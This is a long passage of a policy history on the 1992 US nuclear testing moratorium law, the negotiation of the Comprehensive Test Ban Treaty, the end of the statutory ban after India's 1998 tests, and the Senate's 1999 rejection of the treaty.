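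Weapons spending fell after the Cold War, but only until 1995. By 2019 the department was spending well above Cold War levels, adjusted for inflation, on a stockpile with about 80 per cent fewer operational weapons. Von Hippel blames part of this growth on poor management rather than stewardship. Even so, the halt in testing did not save the money that Simon had hoped in 1992 to spend on schools and clinics.

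Clinton also funded the ability to resume testing. The November directive required the department to be able to hold a test within six months until the 1996 fiscal year, and within two to three years after that. The longer period weakened the reciprocity clause as a threat, because if another country tested after September 1996, the United States could legally resume testing at once but could need two to three years to prepare. In August 1995 Clinton made joining a test ban treaty conditional on stewardship, the upkeep of the laboratories and this readiness to test, according to the International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*.

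## The 1996 deadline and the test-ban treaty negotiations

Under section 507, American tests would end on 30 September 1996 with or without a treaty. If negotiations failed, its own law would bar the United States from testing while China, France and Russia remained free to test. The reciprocity clause reduced this risk, because a foreign test after that date would lift the American ban. Even so, American negotiators had good reason to get the other nuclear powers' signatures before October 1996.

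The deadline also weakened the American negotiators' position. Cohen had warned in 1992 that a fixed end to American tests would leave Washington with nothing to offer, and other governments could see from the law that the United States planned to stop anyway. But a government that tested after the deadline could no longer count on the American ban.

### How the talks began

In the autumn of 1992, the UN General Assembly's annual resolution in favour of a complete test ban passed without a vote for the first time. In *Unfinished Business*, a history of the treaty, Johnson (2009) credits the new American law, which had added a third moratorium to the Russian and French ones. With the resolution, the Assembly in effect told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to prepare for negotiations. The Conference decided everything by consensus, so any of its 38 members could block a treaty. An objector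 could remain anonymous, because the coordinator of its political group could report just that the group had not agreed.

On 10 August 1993, five weeks after Clinton extended the American halt, the Conference adopted a mandate to negotiate "intensively" on a universal and verifiable ban. The mandate set no deadline. It gave the treaty two purposes: preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and contributing to nuclear disarmament. Governments later disagreed about how much disarmament the treaty had to achieve.

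When China conducted a nuclear test in October 1993, a small British organisation called VERTIC identified the explosion within hours, using seismic data and commercially available satellite images. According to Johnson, China first tried to pass the explosion off as an earthquake and admitted the test the next day. Under the criticism that followed, it publicly committed itself for the first time to a test-ban treaty "no later than 1996".

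The talks opened in January 1994 and moved slowly. States without nuclear weapons wanted a treaty before the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference of April 1995, but the five nuclear powers had less reason to hurry. China was still testing, and each of the five wanted an exception for something it might need later.

### The American proposal for an exit after ten years

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had won one such exception in 1993, when the administration agreed to open the talks by asking for a special right to withdraw after ten years. Arms treaties normally let a state leave if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme national interests. Under the American proposal, a state could also leave at the ten-year mark if it doubted the safety or reliability of its stockpile, without having to declare a national emergency.

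The timing made the proposal look worse, because the treaty would have bound the United States most firmly when its own laboratory experts saw no need to test. They expected no problems with the stockpile for at least ten years. Pell told the Senate that the proposal worried governments that suspected the nuclear powers did not intend to stop testing permanently.

The administration dropped the proposed ten-year exit on 30 January 1995, the day it extended the moratorium until a treaty entered into force. In April it was going to ask more than 170 states to give up nuclear weapons permanently, and it could hardly do that while reserving the right to resume its own tests after a decade. Graham had thought the exit minor when he accepted it in 1993. It was probably easy to give up for the same reason, which was that the United States could still leave under the ordinary withdrawal clause.

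### What the nuclear powers promised in 1995

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in May 1995. In the accompanying programme for disarmament, they agreed to complete a test ban treaty "no later than 1996".

The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* argues that the five nuclear powers' support for a test ban gave the other states leverage at the conference. American senators described the exchange similarly. Levin said that committing to a comprehensive ban had been "part and parcel" of getting the extension, and that the United States could not now ignore that commitment.

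This promise allowed until the end of December 1996 to finish a treaty, three months longer than American law did. American policy followed the earlier date. On 31 July 1995 William Perry, the secretary of defence, wrote to Exon that the president had extended the moratorium on the assumption that states would sign a treaty before 30 September 1996. Perry added that the extension was subject to "the same understandings" as before, but did not list them.

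### How small an explosion should the treaty allow?

By the summer of 1995, the hardest question in the Geneva talks was what counted as a test. The governments kept their negotiating positions secret, but in a debate printed in the Congressional Record (1995), Bryan read out the limits that newspapers had reported. The multiples below use the 2,000-pound ton, as the senators did.

| State | Nuclear yield it reportedly wanted to allow | Multiple of the American figure |
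|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 pounds of TNT | 1 |
| Britain | 100 pounds | 25 |
| Russia | 10 tons | 5,000 |
| France | 100 to 200 tons | 50,000 to 100,000 |

China wanted to exempt peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for large excavations. This could have been the widest exemption, because designers can also learn about weapons from an explosion used to dig a canal. Britain and France wanted to permit safety tests, but Johnson records that they withdrew this proposal in 1995.

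The American figure came from the moratorium of 1958–1961, when scientists at Los Alamos secretly conducted hydronuclear experiments. In these experiments, ordinary explosive squeezed a core that contained too little plutonium or uranium for a full nuclear explosion. A chain reaction started but died out almost at once, and the ordinary explosive released more energy than the nuclear material. The experiments could show whether a warhead would produce a nuclear yield if its explosive went off by accident.

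Other governments could see little difference between this and a test. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, pointed out that a 1994 American act imposed sanctions on any state without nuclear weapons that set off a device with a nuclear yield of one pound. The United States was asking to be allowed four pounds.

The exemption also tended to grow. Pell complained that some American defence officials had first asked for a few pounds and were now asking for several tons, or even hundreds of tons.

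### Exon against the hydronuclear money

Republicans won control of the Senate in the 1994 elections. In the summer of 1995 the Armed Services Committee, now under Thurmond, added $50 million to the annual defence bill to prepare for hydronuclear experiments. The administration had not asked for the money. At $10 million to $20 million an experiment, it would have paid for two to five.

On 4 August Exon moved to delete the committee's provision, with Hatfield as his main partner. Three years earlier Exon had made the 15 permitted tests a condition of his support for the moratorium. He now told the Senate that the committee's real aim was to "bust out" of the moratorium and wreck the Geneva talks. He also argued that the bill bypassed the procedure Congress had created, because Section 507 allowed only tests that the president had listed in a report to Congress, and Clinton had listed none.

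Supporters of the money answered that these were experiments, not tests. Reid recalled watching his father, a miner, load four pounds of dynamite into a drill hole. He said that was not very much and offered to write a four-pound limit into the bill. Exon's side had noticed a request in another section for the laboratories to compare limits of up to 40,000 pounds, or 20 tons, and concluded that the committee wanted explosions of that size. Dirk Kempthorne, an Idaho Republican, correctly replied that this was only a request for a report, though the committee had little reason to ask about 20 tons if it wanted nothing above four pounds.

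Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, argued that the treaty could not cover such small explosions because nobody could detect them. He quoted Kennedy, who had said in 1992 that a test ban need not limit safety tests of a few pounds. Kennedy admitted this but said that other states had since made clear that they would not accept such a treaty. Glenn thought that a total ban would be easier to police than a limit of a few pounds, because inspectors would not have to judge whether an explosion at an unknown place had released three pounds or five. Kyl was right about detection, and a total ban did not make small explosions easier to detect. Glenn's argument applies once someone finds evidence, because under a total ban any proof of a nuclear yield is proof of a violation.

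Both sides claimed the administration's support. Exon produced letters from Perry and O'Leary that he said fully supported his amendment, but neither letter mentioned it. Perry wrote that the moratorium policy had not changed and that the government was still reviewing how to maintain the stockpile. O'Leary wrote that the president's budget contained no money for hydronuclear experiments. Kyl said that the Defense Department had recommended such experiments in May and that the White House had overruled it.

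The Senate killed the amendment and left the money in the bill. But each experiment still needed the president's approval, and Hatfield, who now chaired the Appropriations Committee, promised to block the funds.

### What the JASON scientists found

Senators on both sides also quoted JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence. In November 1994 it had concluded, "On balance we oppose hydronuclear testing," partly because such tests would teach new nuclear states more than they would teach the United States. Reid told the Senate that a newer draft supported the experiments. Exon replied that O'Leary had telephoned him, upset at this interpretation, and had sent him the summary dated 3 August. He put the summary into the Congressional Record.

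The passage Reid quoted recommended subcritical experiments, those "that do not reach criticality", meaning they produce no self-sustaining chain reaction. Levin pointed out that these were not the issue before the Senate. The same summary said that nobody had made a persuasive case that hydronuclear experiments were useful.

Drell, who had led the House's safety panel in 1990, chaired the study group, which included veteran warhead designers. The group reviewed every type of warhead the country planned to keep and considered what test explosions of different sizes could reveal about each. The answers depended heavily on boosting, the ignition of hydrogen gas inside the core.

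| Nuclear yield | What the United States could learn, according to JASON |
|---|---|
| None (subcritical) | How weapon materials behave under pressure; useful |
| Up to 4 pounds | At best, that an accident would not cause a nuclear yield; no present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the process before boosting; possibly misleading |
| About 500 tons | Whether boosting begins properly; useful only if tests continue indefinitely |
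| Above about 10 kilotons | Whether a repair to a serious fault works |

The best argument for an exemption was for tests of 500 tons. Scientists could measure the start of boosting in such a test and use it to estimate how the first stage would perform at full strength. But the tests were meant to check parts that the laboratories would remake decades later, and testing an existing warhead would provide little information about a copy built in 2020. Testing would therefore have to continue for as long as the weapons were kept. JASON concluded that this would turn a comprehensive ban into a treaty that only limited the size of tests.

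The exemptions that governments were discussing in Geneva thus had little technical value for the United States. An exemption large enough to help would have been more than other states would tolerate and would have defeated the treaty.

Kyl cited Livermore figures against this view. A third of the designs that entered the stockpile between 1958 and 1987 had needed tests after deployment to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases a test had revealed the fault. JASON reviewed the past faults and blamed most of them on incomplete design work and the weaker computers of the time, much as Kidder had in 1987. It believed the weapon types still in the stockpile no longer had those defects. This judgement covered known faults, and the scientists admitted that remade parts might lower confidence over the longer term. They recommended withdrawing from the treaty if only a large test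 could resolve a fault.

Siegfried Hecker still directed Los Alamos, and he disagreed. His laboratory's plan was to gather hydronuclear data on every weapon in the stockpile.

### Clinton chooses zero yield

On 10 August 1995 France announced that it would support a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. Clinton did the same the next day, a week after the Senate debate. Perry's letter suggests that the administration had not settled the question at the end of July.

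Clinton's decision followed JASON's reasoning, but the scientists had left room for a different choice. They had said that the value of small tests "must be weighed against" the harm to American non-proliferation policy, and Clinton made that judgment three months after the promises at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. A zero limit also ended the bargaining over numbers. As long as the United States wanted a four-pound limit, it had no principled objection to Russia's ten-ton limit. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that Johnson co-founded, counts zero yield among the results that exceeded the expectations held when the talks began.

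Clinton attached six safeguards. Three concerned the stewardship programme, the laboratories and the ability to resume testing. Two promised better monitoring of other countries' tests and better intelligence about their nuclear programmes. JASON had recommended the sixth in almost the same form. Under it, the president would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from the treaty and test if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a type of warhead that they considered critical to deterrence.

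The sixth safeguard addressed the concern behind the ten-year exit, but it made leaving the treaty harder because a president would have to announce publicly that a vital weapon had failed its review and that the country's supreme interests were at stake.

It also conflicted with section 507, which made no exception for a faulty warhead after 30 September 1996. Unless another state had tested, a president who withdrew from the treaty to test a repair would therefore have had to get Congress to change the law, not just consult it as promised.

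Britain accepted zero yield in September 1995, and Russia and China followed. The treaty does not contain the phrase "zero yield." Its first article prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define either term, just as section 507 does not define a test. According to the Arms Control Association, the main negotiating states all understand the article to forbid hydronuclear experiments and permit subcritical ones.

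### France and China finish their tests

France resumed testing while its diplomats negotiated. Jacques Chirac succeeded Mitterrand in May 1995 and announced in June that France would hold up to eight tests in the South Pacific before signing a treaty. It held six, from 5 September 1995 to 27 January 1996, despite protests and boycotts in many countries. France had announced its support for zero yield after the decision to test but before the first explosion, partly in response to the public anger.

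China tested on 15 May 1995, three days after the conference in New York ended, and again in August. It conducted its last tests on 8 June and 29 July 1996 and then declared a moratorium.

None of these explosions could activate the reciprocity clause, because they all took place before 30 September 1996, when the permanent American ban had not yet begun. China's last test came nine weeks before that date.

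The start date gave other states a reason to test early, but the law probably had little effect on the French and Chinese schedules. Both governments expected to sign a treaty in 1996 and would have had to finish testing by then anyway. The deadlines reinforced each other, leading to a burst of testing and then a halt.

The tests did break the condition in Clinton's 1993 pledge that no other nation test, but he did not respond by resuming US testing. If that condition was among Perry's "same understandings", it no longer had any practical force.

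### India, the 44 states and the signing

In December 1995 the General Assembly asked the Conference to finish in time for states to sign the treaty at the start of its next session, in September 1996. Diplomats gather in New York every September, so this date would have been convenient even without the American law.

Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, who chaired the talks in 1996, presented a full draft in May. In June, China dropped its demand for an exemption for peaceful explosions in exchange for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider them. That conference would meet ten years after the treaty enters into force and could allow peaceful explosions only by consensus, so any member could block them.

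The worst remaining dispute was over when the treaty should take effect. A low ratification threshold would have brought it into force quickly, but perhaps without India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain, China and Russia insisted on including them. Article XIV therefore requires ratification by 44 named states that took part in the Conference's work in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. In June of that year the Conference had finally agreed to admit 23 new members, including Israel and North Korea, which are both on the list.

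India objected that the rule put pressure on it to join a treaty it had already rejected. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and it considered a ban one-sided if it let them keep their arsenals. In August, after two and a half years of negotiations, India blocked the text. It could do so alone because adoption required consensus.

Australia took the draft to the General Assembly, which decides by majority. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, six days before the American legal deadline, and 71 states signed that day, including all five nuclear powers.

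| Date | Who set the date | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | US Congress | American tests end, and the president plans for a treaty, by 30 September 1996 |
| October 1993 | China | A treaty no later than 1996 |
| January 1995 | Clinton administration | The moratorium continues, assuming signature by 30 September 1996 |
| May 1995 | Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | Negotiations end no later than 1996 |
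| December 1995 | UN General Assembly | Signature by the start of its session in September 1996 |

Taking the treaty to the Assembly got around India's veto over the text, but India could still prevent the treaty from entering into force because it was one of the 44 states that had to ratify it. The Acronym Institute calls this requirement, set out in Article XIV, the treaty's "Achilles heel". By August 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, 36 of the 44 had ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so nine of the 44 required ratifications are now missing.

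The treaty cannot enter into force unless all 44 listed states ratify it, and with so many states that may not happen even if each is very likely to ratify. Suppose each state had an independent 98 per cent chance of ratifying. The probability that all 44 would do so is 0.98⁴⁴, or about 0.41. The reciprocity clause has a similar weakness, because a single test by any foreign state can end the American ban.

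Signing the treaty still had some effect, because a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose. The five nuclear powers said in 2016 that a nuclear test would do so. An international network of seismic, underwater, sound and radiation sensors already operates, but on-site inspections, which would be the main way to settle a dispute about a very small explosion, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. In US domestic law, section 507 remained the binding prohibition.

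### How much did the law matter?

The strongest argument for section 507 is that it kept the Russian and French testing halts going long enough for negotiations to start. Johnson argues that the American moratorium and the commitment to a treaty by September 1996 "locked" Yeltsin and Mitterrand into their own moratoria, whatever they had originally intended. Both had left themselves room to resume testing. Yeltsin had ordered preparations for new tests, and Mitterrand had said that if the other nuclear powers were stubborn, France would have to look after its own defence. Johnson suspects that Mitterrand expected the Americans to keep testing, so that he could get credit for stopping and then blame them when he resumed, an excuse the law took away.

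She is well informed but not detached. She coordinated Greenpeace's campaign for a test ban until 1992, reported on the Geneva talks throughout, and later interviewed the American, Russian, Chinese and British ambassadors. Her account of the lock fits the sequence of events, but she overstates how firm the lock was, because France broke its moratorium as soon as it had a president who wanted to test.

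The French and Russian decisions to suspend testing also came before the law and helped to cause it, so the law is better understood as the third step in a sequence than as its origin. Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests after years of protest in Kazakhstan, and Mitterrand suspended French tests after the Greens won almost 15 per cent of the vote in regional elections. Without these decisions, Hatfield and Mitchell would have had no foreign moratorium to respond to.

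The end of the Cold War made the moratorium and the treaty negotiations possible. According to the Congressional Research Service, the need for improved warheads fell and pressure for a treaty grew. But this does not explain why American testing stopped when it did. The Bush administration kept testing for nine months after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the testing policy it announced in July 1992 had no end date.

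Clinton's own wishes are a more serious rival explanation, since he had promised a treaty during his campaign and might have pursued one without instruction from Congress. But evidence from inside his administration suggests the law still made a difference. Graham writes that it forced the new government to make "some key decisions" in the spring of 1993, when nearly every agency still favoured more tests.

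Without section 507, Clinton would have inherited a working test programme and would have had to overrule his own officials in his first weeks to stop it. Under the law, testing had already stopped, and anyone who wanted to resume it had to meet the reporting rules. Clinton could keep the halt by not sending Congress a report. He might have stopped the tests without the law, but probably later and with more exceptions.

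The 1995 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference mattered more to the terms of the test-ban treaty than the 1992 law did. The law did not define how small an explosion had to be before it ceased to be a test, and it had no provision on a right to withdraw. The United States gave up the ten-year exit three months before the conference and the four-pound exemption three months after it. Glenn, Levin and Pell argued in August 1995 that states which had just accepted a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty would regard small tests as a breach of faith. That treaty was due for renewal in 1995 regardless of American law, so this pressure was independent of section 507.

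The origin of the 1996 deadline is harder to trace. The year first appeared in the American law of October 1992, and the exact date was simply the end of a US fiscal year. China adopted 1996 as its target twelve months later, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference did so in 1995. States without nuclear weapons would have preferred an earlier treaty, so the others probably took the year from American policy. But China made its commitment while under criticism for a nuclear test, and the General Assembly had its own reasons for choosing September. Perry's letter shows that the statutory date governed American planning, but no comparable document shows that another government accepted 1996 because Congress had written it into law.

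## The condition is met, 1998, and the United States still does not test

The permanent ban began on 1 October 1996, a week after Clinton signed the test-ban treaty, and ended on 11 May 1998, when India exploded nuclear devices beneath the Rajasthan desert. It had lasted a little over 19 months. By the end of 2024, more than 26 years after the ban ended, the United States had still not tested.

### The foreign tests

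India announced three tests on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Pakistan claimed five on 28 May and another on 30 May. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* compares these claims with the seismic records. Terry Wallace, a seismologist, estimated the 11 May explosion at 10 to 15 kilotons, although India had claimed about 43 kilotons for its largest device alone. He found no trace of the 13 May tests and calculated that they could have released at most 100 to 150 tons. American intelligence officials thought Pakistan had probably exploded two devices on 28 May, not five.

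The reciprocity clause required only one test by one foreign state, so these doubts did not matter. India had announced the explosion of 11 May, and instruments abroad had recorded it. If India had conducted only the tests of 13 May, the president would have had an official announcement that seismologists could not confirm, and section 507 gave no rule for deciding whether such an announcement was enough.

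Pakistan's tests had no further legal effect, because the ban had already ended. But they bore out Reid's 1992 warning to the Senate that India and Pakistan feared each other. Pakistan responded to India's tests in 17 days, even though the United States had sent a delegation to dissuade it.

The ban might have ended nine months earlier. In August 1997, more than 40 seismic stations recorded a disturbance near the Russian test site at Novaya Zemlya, and American officials suspected a nuclear explosion. Medalia (2001), in *Nuclear Weapons*, a briefing for Congress, recounts that three months later a panel of outside experts told the CIA that the event had taken place in the Kara Sea and was unrelated to the test site. The government then dropped its claim. During those three months, a president who wanted to test could have argued that Russia had ended the ban by testing, since the clause did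 not require anyone to certify a foreign test. Clinton did not want to test, so the false alarm did not lead to a US test.

There is no evidence that the clause discouraged India. Prime Minister Atal Behari Vajpayee wrote to Clinton that his country faced a "deteriorating security [and] nuclear environment", and referred indirectly to China and Pakistan. Many analysts think domestic politics mattered more, because Vajpayee led a fragile coalition that had been in office for less than two months and his party had long promised a bomb. An end to the American ban did not threaten India, because India was not arming against the United States. Direct diplomacy had apparently worked better in late 1995, when American officials detected preparations for a test and persuaded an earlier Indian government to call it off.

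North Korea later conducted six nuclear tests, in October 2006, May 2009, February 2013, January and September 2016, and September 2017. Any one of them would have ended the ban if India's tests had not already done so.

If the clause had instead suspended the ban for one year after each foreign test, a wording Congress never considered in 1992, the ban would have been in force for about three-quarters of the period, based on the dates of those tests.

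| Wording | State of the ban from October 1996 to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| A Russian test ends it (the Senate's text) | In force throughout, unless very small Russian experiments count |
| The president must certify that a foreign test harms American interests (Cohen's proposal) | In force until a president chooses to certify |
| Any foreign test ends it (the enacted clause) | Ended after 587 days |
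| Any foreign test suspends it for one year (hypothetical) | In force for about 21½ of 28 years |

### Nobody announces the end of the ban

On 13 May 1998 Clinton sent Congress a written determination that India had detonated a nuclear explosive device, and on 30 May he sent one about Pakistan. He made both under the Arms Export Control Act, which required him to cut off aid, arms sales and credit to any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers once he made such a finding. He had therefore certified the fact that ended the testing ban, but under a different law. Section 507 required no finding, and there is no sign that he issued a notice under it or that Congress asked for one.

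People who followed the subject closely also passed over the point. A chapter of the Congressional Research Service's 1998 report discussed what the tests meant for the test-ban treaty but did not mention the 1992 law. *India's Nuclear Tests Show Folly of Rushing Test Ban Treaty* (Spring, 1998), a Heritage Foundation paper published ten days after the first Indian explosion, noted that Bush had signed a moratorium into law, then discussed Clinton's negotiations. The Congressional Research Service came closer in December 2025, when it quoted the clause and added, "Several foreign states have conducted nuclear tests since 1996," but it left readers to conclude for themselves that the ban had ended.

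The same briefing describes an American "voluntary moratorium" since 1992. That description is accurate for the period after 11 May 1998, but not for the nine-month halt of 1992–93 or the 587 days of the permanent ban, when the president had no choice.

Clinton had a good reason not to announce that the United States was now free to test. Throughout May he was calling on India and Pakistan to sign the test-ban treaty "immediately and without conditions", according to the Arms Control Association, and such an announcement would have weakened the appeal. His own moratorium was also unaffected, because since January 1995 he had tied it to a treaty's entry into force and no longer to other countries' restraint.

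It is harder to explain why the treaty's opponents did not mention that the 1992 ban had lapsed. They may have seen little use in a right to test that Clinton would not exercise and that ratification would have taken away again. Trent Lott of Mississippi, the Republican majority leader, said that the Asian tests showed "the irrelevance of U.S. action" on the treaty. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, called the treaty "scarcely more than a sham" as a barrier to proliferation. Both senators were trying to keep the treaty from banning tests, and the lapse of the 1992 law's ban did not help them do that.

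The sanctions caused much more trouble than the end of the testing ban, because they required President Clinton to act, while the reciprocity clause only allowed him to resume testing. American farmers stood to lose sales to Pakistan, and in July Congress exempted credit for food exports. In October it let the president waive many of the other penalties for a year, and he eased several in November.

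### What remained of section 507

By May 1998 the nine-month halt, the periods for permitted tests and the reporting rules had all expired. Section 507 therefore no longer entitled Congress to receive a report before a test or to disapprove one.

The spending rule in subsection (a) had no end date, but it probably no longer restricted anything once India had tested. The reciprocity clause lifts "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing" in general terms, and it would have achieved nothing if a foreign test lifted the prohibition but left the United States unable to pay for a test. A lawyer could still argue that subsection (a) blocked all funding, because the section had authorised tests only up to 1996 and no later test could comply. No court has had to decide the question.

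Congress moved the clause, subsection (f), into the permanent collection of federal statutes on nuclear weapons through a defence act of 24 November 2003, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2018). The clause had previously stood in a note to a section on public health and welfare. The drafters of the act cited Public Law 102-337 instead of 102-377, but the editors of the Code made the transfer anyway, "to reflect the probable intent of Congress". Their notes do not record what became of the other subsections.

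On 2 January 2013 Congress restated the clause word for word and added a second paragraph, which forbids spending to maintain the ability to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. This ban has no exception for foreign tests, so it still applies.

Congress had thus enacted, for a second time, a ban whose condition for ending had been met by India almost 15 years earlier. The 2013 text counts any foreign test after 30 September 1996. This wording weighs against the argument that, because legislators do not pass a law without effect, the text must have created a new ban that only a later foreign test could end. The argument would have made little practical difference, because North Korea tested on 12 February 2013, 41 days after the restatement became law.

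The simplest explanation for the restatement is that Congress was tidying the statutes without reconsidering the policy. It could have changed the date if it had wanted to restore the ban. Its real power over testing was its ability to refuse funding in the annual spending bills.

### The Senate rejects the treaty

Ratifying the test-ban treaty would have been another way to restore a legal commitment. Clinton had sent it to the Senate in September 1997. Helms told Clinton in January 1998 that the treaty ranked very low among his committee's priorities, and the Asian tests then gave opponents a further reason to wait, but administration officials said the tests made American ratification more urgent.

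All 45 Democratic senators wrote to Helms in July 1999 asking for hearings. Two months later Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, threatened to obstruct the Senate's business until it took up the treaty. Lott knew he had the votes to defeat it, and on 30 September he surprised the Democrats by offering a quick vote. If they refused, they would probably have to wait until the next Congress. According to the Arms Control Association, they reluctantly agreed to 18 hours of debate followed by a vote, with no prior report from the Foreign Relations Committee.

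The debate turned on whether the United States could detect cheating and whether it could keep its own weapons reliable.

On 3 October the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor very small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. Critics could also point to 1998, when American intelligence missed India's preparations at a site it already knew about. Kyl, who led much of the opposition, had warned that because of the consequences, governments seldom accuse a treaty partner of a violation.

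Supporters replied that the treaty would improve matters, since nobody could demand an inspection of a suspicious site until it entered into force. Drell had argued in June 1998 that the seismic network had detected, located and identified India's main explosion. He thought the treaty should not be judged by whether monitors could detect tiny tests, because such tests were of doubtful value to a weapons designer. This was consistent with his JASON group's 1995 findings about American tests. The critics were right that some violations would go undetected, but they also needed to show that these violations would give a rival an important advantage. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2002 that they would not.

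The directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators they were somewhat uncertain about the stockpile's future reliability without tests. Six former secretaries of defence urged the Senate to reject the treaty, and 32 Nobel laureates in physics urged it to approve. In 1998 Spring had asked whether weapons could last for decades without replacement, citing the Minuteman III missile, first deployed in 1970. The example was poor because a ban on nuclear explosions does not stop a country from building a new missile, and the Minuteman III was still in service in 2024. His more serious point was that stewardship was new and the Senate would learn more about it by waiting.

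One supporter, in a speech in the Congressional Record, relied on assurances from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defence, William Cohen. Cohen, who as a senator in 1992 had been among the most persistent critics of the testing amendment, was now defending a treaty that would have made the halt permanent.

By the second week of October both sides could see that the treaty would fail, and 62 senators signed a letter asking their leaders to postpone the vote. But the Senate had fixed the schedule by unanimous consent, and a few members refused to change it. Republicans wanted Clinton to promise in writing not to bring the treaty back during his presidency, but he would not. Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, asked for 15 minutes to speak before a procedural vote on 13 October, and Lott objected.

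That evening the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with Byrd voting "present". Approval needed 67 votes. Four Republicans voted for the treaty, and no Democrat voted against it.

The next day Clinton told reporters that the Senate was abandoning an agreement that "requires other countries to do what we have already done", according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *The President's News Conference* (1999). Many of the senators who had defeated it did not want to resume testing. John Warner of Virginia, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, saw "no technical urgency" for tests, and Thad Cochran of Mississippi said that the moratorium should continue, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). This was consistent with opposing the treaty, because a president could end a moratorium in a day if a warhead failed, but would have to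 withdraw from a treaty.

No statute or ratified treaty now prohibited the United States from conducting underground tests of up to 150 kilotons. The remaining restraints were the president's policy and the US signature on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

### Did the signature hold presidents back?

A country that signs a treaty has a duty not to defeat its purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Some critics took this duty seriously. An article in the Congressional Record the day before the vote asked whether the Republican majority would let the treaty "continue to bind the United States for the foreseeable future", and said that a vote to postpone would have that effect.

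The signature probably mattered to Clinton, who wanted another vote, and to Barack Obama, who promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" but never had enough support in the Senate to try. It does not explain why George W. Bush conducted no tests in his eight years in office, since he went a long way towards renouncing the treaty. In January 2002 J.D. Crouch, an assistant secretary of defence, said that the administration opposed ratification but would keep to the moratorium. In June 2007 Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, repeated that it did not support the treaty or intend to seek the Senate's consent. Donald Trump's first administration also declined to seek ratification and kept the moratorium, while supporting the treaty's monitoring network, according to the Arms Control Association.

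### The cost of testing first

When India tested, Japan suspended aid loans reportedly worth nearly $1 billion, and several European countries imposed sanctions. After Pakistan followed, 46 members of the Conference on Disarmament jointly condemned both countries. No coalition could have punished the United States in the same way, but an American test would have damaged the US case against other countries' nuclear programmes and given Russia and China an excuse to resume testing. International Information Programs reported that even Warner, who opposed the treaty, had tried to avoid a formal rejection because of the message it would send abroad.

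Those who favor testing despite this harm can say that defenders of the moratorium exaggerate it. The sanctions on India and Pakistan began to ease within months. After the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, Spurgeon Keeny, who directed the Arms Control Association, predicted in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* that the vote would soon spur both countries to test again. Neither had done so by 2024. Other governments evidently do not copy every American decision, though rejecting a treaty is a much weaker provocation than exploding a bomb.

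In May 2020, more than 20 years after the legal ban had ended, senior officials in the Trump administration discussed holding a test. Advocates thought the provocation might help Washington bring Russia and China into three-way talks on limiting their arsenals. Opponents answered that a test could prompt other countries to test and lead to an arms race. The administration did not test, and it later reaffirmed the moratorium, but these events do not show which argument stopped the test.

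### The advantage of more than 1,000 tests

The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests by its own count, including 24 with Britain, far more than Russia or China had. If every country stops testing, the one with the most data keeps its lead. A senator made this argument for the treaty in 1999, and Clinton acknowledged it. In remarks printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1999), he said other governments might complain that the Americans had "a big advantage" because they were spending $4.5 billion on maintaining their stockpile.

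Hecker made the same argument in a November 2025 article. Thirty years earlier, as director of Los Alamos, he had wanted hydronuclear data on every American weapon. He now warned that an American test would free Russia and China, which had run fewer tests and had weaker computers, to test and catch up. The Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 41* reported that Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, also argued at a Senate hearing that if the United States tested and China followed, "it just helps the Chinese".

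This explanation fits the American response to the tests that met the clause's condition. India, Pakistan and North Korea were so far behind that their tests did not threaten the American lead, but an American test might have prompted Russian and Chinese tests that would have. The explanation also makes the American moratorium look less generous, and the Reagan White House had once dismissed Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons in the same way.

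A former Trump official took the opposite view in 2024 and called for tests of new weapons to maintain "technical and numerical superiority" over the Russian and Chinese arsenals combined. He was right that old data may not settle questions about new designs. But his proposal would preserve the US lead only if the United States learned more from new tests than its rivals did, and the country that has tested least would probably learn the most from testing again.

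### Confidence in the weapons

Stewardship gave presidents a more direct reason not to test. The laboratory directors have made the required certification every year since 1996, according to the American Foreign Service Association. The National Academy panel concluded in 2002 that the country could maintain confidence in its existing weapons without periodic tests. No president has announced a fault that only a nuclear test could resolve.

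Bush's officials never assumed this confidence would last. They planned to shorten the time needed to prepare a test, and Rice said in 2007, "We cannot, however, provide guarantees regarding the voluntary moratorium." She argued that a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, would make a return to testing less likely. When a Senate bill called for ratification of the treaty that year, the administration objected that it would be "imprudent to tie the hands of a future administration" that might need to test an ageing warhead. It had no plan to test but wanted to keep the freedom to do so, which India's test had restored.

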